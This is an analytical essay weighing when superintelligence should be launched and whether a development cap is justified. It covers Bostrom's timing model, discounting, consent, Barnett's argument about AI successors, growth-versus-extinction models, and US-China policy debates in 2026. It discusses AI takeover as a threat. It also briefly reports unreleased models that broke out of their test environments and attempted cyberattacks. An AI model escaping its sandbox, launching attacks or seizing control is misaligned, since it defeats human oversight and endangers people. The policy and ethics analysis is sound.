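| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
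| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

In the model, the best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little, unless the risk is extreme. At a starting risk of 5%, the best choice is to launch at once even if the risk would fall by 10% a year.

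These waits hardly depend on how long people would live after a successful launch, provided that they would live a very long time. Replacing Bostrom's 1,400 years with a billion only shortens the best wait in the 50% example from 9.4 years to 9.1. A forum critic was wrong to claim that choosing a million or a billion years would have made nearly every case come out as "launch immediately", though Bostrom admitted that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. The best wait would change more, to about 19 years, if a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40.

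A more serious problem is that the model assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 per year before the launch. At that rate, 2.5% of people die each year, which is 200 million out of eight billion. The true number is 62 million. Over ten years, the model's rate adds up to about 1.8 billion deaths, almost three times as many as the real rate gives. Real death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply in old age, so people can have an average of 40 years left even if few of them die in the next ten.

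If the death rate is set at the actual figure of about 0.8% instead of 2.5%, people in the example with a 50% risk falling 10% a year should wait about 20 years, until the risk is about 6%. The exact answer would be a little shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages. With realistic death rates, Bostrom's method therefore supports a delay about twice as long as the one he reports for this case.

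Waiting too long also loses fewer years of life than launching too soon. Even with Bostrom's original death rate, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 reduces average remaining life from about 910 years to 813, while launching immediately reduces it to 700.

For a low training cap, the most important unknown is how quickly the risk would fall while the cap was in force. Scher and colleagues expect their halt might last for decades. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, a halt of about twenty years can be in the interest of people alive today. If it falls only 1% a year, the best choice under the basic model is not to wait at all, but using the actual death rate in the formula makes the best wait a little over twenty years. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk would fall, and the rate might well depend on whether people can study stronger models.

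People might also lose fewer years of life to a cap if medicine improved in the meantime. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. Their risk of dying during the wait would then be no greater than over ten years at today's death rates. Critics on the forum objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far. He sees some hope that AI could speed it up even before superintelligence, which he considers another reason for any pause to come late.

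### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst off

So far the model has valued a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future simply because it is distant. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today. Discounting makes most of the 1,400 years nearly worthless but barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying in a botched launch.

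Bostrom also considers risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. He represents this by raising a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years, x, to a power:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0, people care only about the average length of life. Bostrom's main value, 0.26, comes from studies of how people value length of life and implies mild caution. Before any discounting, someone with that value would refuse a coin flip between dying today and doubling their remaining life, but would accept it if winning multiplied their remaining life by 2.6. A person with 40 years left would take a 50% chance of dying today in return for a 50% chance of living another 104 years. Anyone who finds that reckless should want longer waits than the model gives.

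In the table below, each row adds one feature to the row above it.

| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, not falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch at once | launch at once |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | never launch |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | launch at once | launch at once |
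| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | launch at once |

The waits change little in the columns where risk falls 10% a year. Where risk falls slowly or not at all, the answer switches between launching at once and waiting for a generation or forever. Bostrom says his checks shift the results without overturning them, which is true of the waits when safety improves steadily. But someone who expects little progress could use the same model to support either side, depending on how much they discount the future and how good they expect life with superintelligence to be.

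The model says never to launch only if two conditions hold: the risk does not fall, and it is above a certain limit. If the risk falls at all, launching eventually becomes worthwhile, although the wait can be absurdly long. With discounting at 3%, for instance, an 80% risk that falls by 0.1% a year calls for a wait of 612 years. When the risk stays the same and life is no better after a launch, the limit is

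1 − (m1 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ)

where ρ is the discount rate. Without discounting, this is the familiar 97%. At a discount rate of 1.5% it falls to 61%, at 3% to 44%, and at 5% to 32%. The striking number at the start of Bostrom's paper therefore depends on caring as much about one's thousandth year as about the next one. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit at 3% would go back up to 72%.

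The best delay differs between the old and the young, which these averages don't show. For the 50% risk that falls 10% a year, using eight remaining years in the formula instead of 40 makes it best to launch at once, while using 60 makes it best to wait nearly 13 years. Even that wait is too short for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, who already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. Such a person loses almost nothing by waiting until that rate begins to rise with age.

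Bostrom argues that the best launch date would be earlier under prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life is worse. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them will not live long enough to see the odds improve. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

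Someone might reply that an 80-year-old, unlike a child, has already had a full life. If years beyond about seventy added little, the best launch date would be much later, because an early launch would put the young at risk for years that hardly counted. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people value late years less because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

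Bostrom's reply is a defense of the value of old people's lives, but he does not settle who counts as worst off. After a failed launch, the people with the shortest lives would be the children it had killed. A prioritarian who looks at how lives turn out, not just at people's prospects today, has a reason to give those children extra weight too. Bostrom gives no numbers for this part of his argument, so his claim that priority for the worst off shortens the wait is much less secure than his results on discounting.

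### Consent and reckless gambles

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that anyone who wants to take this risk needs the informed consent of the people exposed to it. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, but he does not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

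Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, and would question the sanity of anyone who offered it. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but the burden of finding out what people want is on those who would take the risk. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related complaint on the forum that the model leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world to continue, and to live in a world they understand.

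Bostrom answered Kulveit that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, while concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. He thinks the two might roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not written. On who should decide, he said that working out the consequences of a choice is useful whoever makes it, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not meet Häggström's demand, because no company or government gains permission to act just because the estimate of life expectancy is favourable.

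The cap also raises a problem of consent. Under the MIRI agreement, a coalition led by two governments could stop development for decades, and people who died of disease in the meantime might not have agreed to that. Häggström's rule treats not building as the default, which needs nobody's permission. The best reason for this default is that a majority that refuses this year can still agree later, while consent can't be withdrawn after a takeover. This doesn't help someone who will die this year, but it is a good reason to ask for more agreement before an irreversible launch than before a cap that governments can lift.

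Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that if earlier generations had followed this reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The model does rule out some of these gambles. Under it, someone with 40 years left should risk immediate death for a life of 1,400 years only if the chance of success is at least 2.9%, and no medieval elixir came close to that. But without discounting, the required chance shrinks as the promised lifespan grows. For a life of a million years, it is just 0.004%.

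Discounting removes much of this problem. At 3% a year, an endless life of the same quality is worth less than twice as much as the 40 years a person already expects, so the gamble needs a success chance of about 55%. The problem returns if the gamble promises a vastly better life, because that can make up for a very low chance of success. Habryka's objection is therefore strong against the 97% result and weaker against the waits in the discounted models, which usually come from modest gambles.

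His example also draws on the value of the generations that would never have existed, which the model leaves out. An earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), suggested that accepting risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept higher risks.

### What Bostrom says follows

Bostrom told his critics on the forum that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the right one, all things considered. He wanted to work out its implications because he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Governments cannot simply choose a launch date, and an attempt to impose a pause could fail or do harm, for example by driving development into secret programmes or turning into a permanent ban.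 His tentative practical lesson is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down just before full deployment, when he expects a brief pause to do the most good.

Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions readers draw from his calculations. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison in support of speeding up and forget its assumptions, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter the month it came out, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (*Import AI 445*, 2026). The line below the heading did say that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

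## Does the answer change when future generations and growth are counted?

The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom had asked how much is lost through delay if everyone who might ever live counts equally, and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Economists have since added another benefit to the comparison, the chance that AI makes people much richer.

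### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

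Even with these numbers, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and policy can shift the date when they are settled by only years or decades. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

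A ten-year delay is tiny by comparison. Suppose that a good future would last a billion years, each as valuable as the next. If T is its length, d the delay and p the risk of extinction, its expected value in years is

(1 − p) × (T − d)

With a 10% risk and no delay, this comes to 900 million years. With a 9% risk and a ten-year delay, it is almost 910 million, because the lower risk adds ten million years and the delay subtracts only about nine years. Even if the future lasted only a thousand years, the delay would be slightly better.

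The argument works on any view that gives each extra person's welfare full weight, however many others exist and whenever they live, not only on strict utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing. Bostrom adds that some discounting of the future would not change the conclusion, but the discount rate has to be very low. If nearly all the value comes after the launch, a ten-year delay at a discount rate of 3% a year loses 26% of it, which a one-percentage-point cut in risk cannot make up for. The cut outweighs the delay only at rates below about 0.1% a year.

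The 2003 calculation also treats waiting as safe, although a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime. According to Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with some ten percentage points coming from AI. Spread evenly over eighty years, the other dangers add about 0.08 points a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove them, a ten-year delay would lower the chance of survival by about 0.8 points, offsetting most of the gain from a one-point cut in AI risk.

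Binder's model of AGI deployment makes this trade-off explicit. As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises it, the wait should end when the yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, the best wait with Ord's background risk is about 39 years, by which time the AI risk is about 0.8%. For the same case, the life-expectancy model gave 9.4 years, or about 20 with realistic death rates. If the background risk were only 0.01% a year, the best wait would be about 60 years. Counting future generations therefore makes a much longer halt worthwhile, but for decades rather than millions of years.

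### Barnett's argument about AI successors

Matthew Barnett, who objects to a pause because of the deaths it would cause, also rejects this argument for delay. He agrees that preventing an asteroid from killing all complex life would have enormous value, because nothing would replace that life. He argues that an AI takeover is different because the AI systems would remain, and could spread through the galaxy and build a civilisation full of beings whose lives are worth living. A strict utilitarian gives a being's wellbeing the same weight whether it is biological or artificial, so on that view a future without humans could still have value.

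Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that is not part of utilitarianism. He compares an AI takeover to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next. He thinks a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed. But if the harm to them is the reason to avoid it, he says, their interest in living longer also counts, and may favour faster development when the risk is low.

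Barnett's argument depends on how good the AI successors' civilisation would be. Let v be its value as a share of the value of a future that humans control. Preventing a takeover then saves only 1 − v of the future's value. If v is 0.99, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point still saves a ten-thousandth of that value, equivalent to 100,000 years out of a billion. On Bostrom's original assumptions, Barnett's argument therefore works only if AI successors do about as well as humans on average, or better. If waiting carries Ord's background risk, the argument works even if they do much worse. A ten-year delay that cuts takeover risk by one percentage point then stops being worthwhile once v exceeds about a fifth.

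Barnett does not claim to know v. He says there is little evidence either way, so utilitarians should suspend judgement about the distant future and look at the effects on people alive today. He concedes that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AI successors would be unconscious, would suffer, or would create less value than humans.

Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, which is one reason to doubt that the successors' lives would have value. If they cannot be conscious, they might run a huge economy in which nobody feels anything. Barnett answers that many people who argue for delay accept theories on which a computer with the right structure would be conscious. But even conscious successors might fill the universe with things of no value. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks a takeover would most likely lead to a future with little or no conscious experience.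 The successors might also suffer, perhaps in vast numbers of copies, which would make v negative.

Critics of Barnett also point out that an AI that took over would not be a random successor, because its willingness to kill or subdue billions of people would show that it gives their welfare little weight. A society that kept control could study what AI systems experience and want, and could later share the future with them or hand it over. This is a strong reason to delay, and it holds even if some possible successors would be better than humans, as long as humans use the time well. Barnett worries that they would instead align AI with human interests and entrench themselves, even if AI successors would have created more value.

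Other reasons for preferring human survival are not utilitarian. Most people want humanity to continue, and they might reasonably give that wish weight, as parents do when they want a child and would not accept a robot instead. Some philosophers hold that failing to create a happy being harms nobody, which would include AI systems that are never built. People may also have obligations to earlier generations, who built institutions for their descendants, and to the next generation of humans, who will share many of their values.

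Barnett doubts that people wish very strongly for humanity to continue, because they spend most of their money on themselves and their families. This is weak evidence, since one household's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives. A harder problem for his critics is that these reasons do not give extinction astronomical weight. Someone who says that unborn AI systems have no claim to exist has to say the same of unborn humans, and then the trillions of lives in Bostrom's argument no longer count. There would still be a serious reason to avoid extinction, but people would have to weigh it against the deaths that delay causes.

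### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) lets people run a powerful AI for as long as they choose. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant. One more year of use is worthwhile as long as

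v(c) < g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6 today.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra goods matter less. The speed of this change depends on γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. Wellbeing in a year is

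u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where ū is a constant that sets the value of being alive. If γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it.

Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People should then run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so people should not run the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures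 to illustrate the trade-off, so the model is no guide to what to do until there is a much better estimate of the risk.

In the model, poorer people also accept more risk for growth than richer people do. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would accept a 2% yearly risk in exchange for some growth, but the average American would not. A worldwide cap is therefore a greater sacrifice for the poor, if they would share in the growth.

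Gambling on AI is less attractive if consumption also grows without it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model by letting consumption grow 2% a year whenever the AI is off. At a 1% yearly risk and with γ just above 1, this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

A second model by Jones compares using AI for good with never using it. The whole risk of extinction comes at the start. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with an AI that turns out to be safe, the highest acceptable risk is

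δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

The table shows this limit when growth without AI is 2% a year. "Unlimited consumption" is the case in which AI immediately makes people infinitely rich.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

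When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because wellbeing is already near its ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk. The model discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. People could then accept a 25% chance of losing that future even if they gained no wealth.

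If AI brings only wealth, putting more weight on future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, because extinction would destroy a longer future that was going to be rich anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90%. Jones gets this result by lowering the yearly shrinkage to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable.

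This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument, but people in the model must use AI now or never. The model also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. If people could launch a safer AI ten years later, they would get almost all of that larger future with less risk of losing it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work is still lowering the risk.

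He also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should set lower limits than those in the table.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that growth would accelerate sharply only if AI took over the main decisions in the economy, because slow human decision-making would otherwise limit it. In their terms, a takeover can be good if the AI's goals include human flourishing and can still be corrected. They count only human welfare, so Barnett's successors have no value in their model.

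A benevolent planner chooses between growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and much faster growth with one. Wellbeing takes the form

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ plays the same role as γ does for Jones, and C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. If p is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, the planner accepts it only when

(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

with W₁ standing for total welfare after a successful takeover and W₀ for total welfare without one. In their preferred case, θ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year. The planner then accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. With θ at 1 the limit is 45%, and with θ at 2 it is about one in 87,000.

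Extinction might also come later, for instance because the side effects of rapid growth build up. In the paper's preferred case, the planner would accept AI that was certain to end humanity only if the end came at least 196 years after the takeover. With θ at 1, 42 years would be enough. Both answers would shock someone who gives future generations full weight. They arise because a discount rate of 3% makes the distant future almost worthless.

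The planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, if θ is 1. This is less drastic than it sounds, because in a world where consumption grows 30% a year, losing seven-eighths of it sets people back only about seven years. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, reaches a more modest figure. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Both models support more spending on safety, though they differ on when the remaining risk would justify a ban.

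### Why the limits differ so much

The gap between 0.28% and the limits Jones finds comes mostly from the different values placed on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. With θ at 1.5, that puts wellbeing at 99.5% of its maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the 6 years Jones takes from American data. If their model used 6, with everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%.

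Their very low limit is therefore less reliable than it looks. People who valued a year of life at 430 years of consumption would give up almost everything they owned to avoid small risks of dying, and few people do. Both models show that extra wealth justifies much less risk when wellbeing has a ceiling, so that result is more reliable.

Assumptions about mortality cause another large gap. Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their main calculation. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises the limit from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2. The life-expectancy model reaches 97% because it assumes that AI nearly abolishes death. Whether a superintelligence could do that depends on biology and medicine, not on ethical theory.

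Whose lives count, how much the future matters, and whether AI successors could replace human ones are ethical questions. The remaining questions are empirical: how large the risk is, how quickly it would fall during a halt, and what AI would do for health and growth. Better evidence could reduce the uncertainty about these, but two people who agreed on all the empirical answers could still disagree about a cap if one discounted the future at 3% a year and the other did not discount it.

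### A ten-year cap and a permanent one

Most of these limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, so they are of little use for judging a temporary cap unless someone adds a waiting period. That is easy to do in Jones's second model. Suppose that γ is 2, that AI would raise growth to 10% and halve the death rate, and that consumption grows 2% a year during a ten-year wait. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk at launch from 20% to below about 17%, or from 10% to about 5%.

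Of the rates of safety progress used earlier, a 10% annual fall in risk would be more than enough to justify a ten-year wait, since it would cut a 20% risk to 7% and a 10% risk to 3.5%. A 1% annual fall would not be enough in either case. If AI brought growth but did not lengthen lives, the wait would not need to reduce risk as much. It would be worthwhile if it cut a 4% risk to below about 3%. At a 10% risk, it would be worthwhile even if the risk did not fall, because never launching would already be better than launching at once.

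Short pauses do not always pass this kind of test. Houlden models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety. All these calculations assume that a year of waiting adds the same amount of safety whenever it comes, but models of pacing cast doubt on this.

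A permanent cap is much harder to justify for anyone who gives future generations full weight. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A ban that kept humanity from ever settling the stars could fit that definition. Let w be the value of the best future that people could reach without superintelligence, as a share of the future they could reach with a safe one. If p is the risk of takeover and v is again the value of an AI successor civilisation, never launching is better than launching now only if

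w > (1 − p) + p × v

If the takeover risk were 20% and the successors' civilisation were worthless, a permanent ban would be better than launching only if people could achieve more than 80% as much without superintelligence as with it. If that civilisation were half as good as a human one, the threshold would rise to 90%. Someone who expects almost certain doom could accept a permanent ban even if people could achieve only a small fraction as much without superintelligence, but would still do better to wait and launch later if the risk could ever fall.

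The temporary halt that Scher and colleagues propose could become permanent if governments never agreed that the danger had passed. If w is one half, each percentage point of probability that the halt becomes permanent reduces the expected value of the future by half a point. A halt with a 10% chance of becoming permanent would then have to cut the risk of takeover by about five points just to offset that loss.

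## Would states and firms outside the agreement take the lead?

Every calculation so far assumes that a halt would stop development. Whether it would do so depends on which states and firms stay outside the agreement and how far behind they are when the cap begins.

### How soon outsiders could catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up may take longer than the current lead because the rival has fewer chips than the leader had at the same stage, and because a halted leader releases no new models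 to copy.

A deal between the United States and China would hold for longer. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. These are all estimates of how soon an outsider could match existing models. Models may have to be much more capable than those to be dangerous, so an outsider might take the lead long before it had a dangerous model.

Some newer evidence about the gap is available, but it is rough. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that it ranked fourth among 189 models in a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding security flaws. Zhou concludes that the gap keeps narrowing.

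A ranking doesn't show how many months separate two models, though, and it covers only models that companies have released. American companies had stronger models in their laboratories that summer. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes powerful unreleased models that broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. The American lead is therefore probably larger than the ranking suggests.

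The Chinese releases matter more for the two-year estimate. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, all let anyone download the parameters of their best models. A third country that wanted to overtake the signatories could start from Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead of from scratch, and with enough chips it might need less than two years.

A cap could also drive firms abroad. It is hard to say how fast they would train models there, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. Zhou mentions a computing centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, where the Dutch company Nebius has room for 60,000 AI chips. If these were H100s working at half their top speed, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's cap, in under ten hours. They could match the estimated training run of GPT-6 Astra in about a year. Finland would be unlikely to defy a treaty that the United States and China both supported,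 but another government might welcome a centre of that size.

Building a data centre takes time. In April 2026 OpenAI suspended a project in north-east England that would have used up to 31,000 chips. British industrial electricity costs about four times as much as American or Finnish electricity, and a connection to the grid takes three to eight years. OpenAI said it would go ahead when energy costs and regulation were suitable. Companies evidently choose sites partly on the basis of local regulation, but a firm moving to avoid a cap could wait years for power unless it found a data centre already running. It could also stay at home and rent chips abroad. Its researchers could move in weeks and take their know-how with them, but they would still need chips.

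A short halt by one country may still be useful. In Gan's model, a leading developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the monthly danger from an AI model of a given strength about every three months. Six months would cut the danger to about a quarter, and a year to about an eighteenth. The developer could then resume roughly level with its rival. Nobody has measured the speed of safety research, so Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The rival's models would become safer only if the rival adopted the same methods.

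Scher and colleagues, however, think their halt might last for decades. A lead of six months, or even two years, is no help over that period. The objection is therefore decisive against a long-lasting low cap in the United States alone, and nearly as strong against a deal between two countries that does nothing about other countries.

### What American leaders said in the autumn of 2026

American politicians who raise the objection are mostly thinking of a halt by the United States alone. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call for companies and governments to slow down, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they shared his concerns. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports the reactions in Washington the next day. President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson,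 the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety instead, and urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. But competitors may overtake a company that slows down alone, just as they may overtake a country that does.

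Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has used the starkest language, saying four days before Amodei's essay that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). After the essay he left more room for talks. Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reports that by 16 September he was open to discussing shared risks with China. In early October he criticised AI "alarmism" but agreed that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

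Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September talks to explore a joint slowdown.

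Trump ruled that out just after the summit. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to what he calls the climate change hoax. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for refusing to work with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This objection is broader than Johnson's, which doesn't apply to a cap that also binds China. Trump's reason counts against any agreement that would make the United States lose its lead.

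In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't, so the United States can't. The argument is valid, but it depends on a prediction about Chinese policy, and Thompson says many who rely on that prediction admit they are not experts on China. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries reversed and quote Trump as evidence that America won't slow down.

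### How a slowdown looks from Beijing

China rejected the American warnings of September as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Its leaders worry more that people will use AI to tear society apart. Before the September summit, Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) suggested that Xi might answer a request for a slowdown by telling the Americans to deal with their own AI if they thought it was out of control. If the most dangerous models are American, China has an obvious reason to ask why it should accept limits too.

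Another reason for reluctance is the suspicion that a slowdown would serve to contain China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls remarking in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One reply does not establish Chinese policy, but it shows that a Chinese official might see such a deal as a way for the stronger side to keep its lead while the weaker one declines. American leaders make this suspicion more reasonable when they say openly that they want to stay ahead.

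Chinese views of the danger may be changing. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage such risks alone. He or she also accuses unnamed countries of repeatedly imposing export controls, splitting the AI supply chain and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and blames them for a loss of trust that has made joint risk assessment harder.

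jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, points out that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. He also has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. Zhipu, for instance, wants its next model to train itself. A company that expects AI to stop near the human level has much less reason to accept a low cap than one that fears a takeover.

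The *Qiushi* essay came out on the day the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail, jacquesthibs notes.

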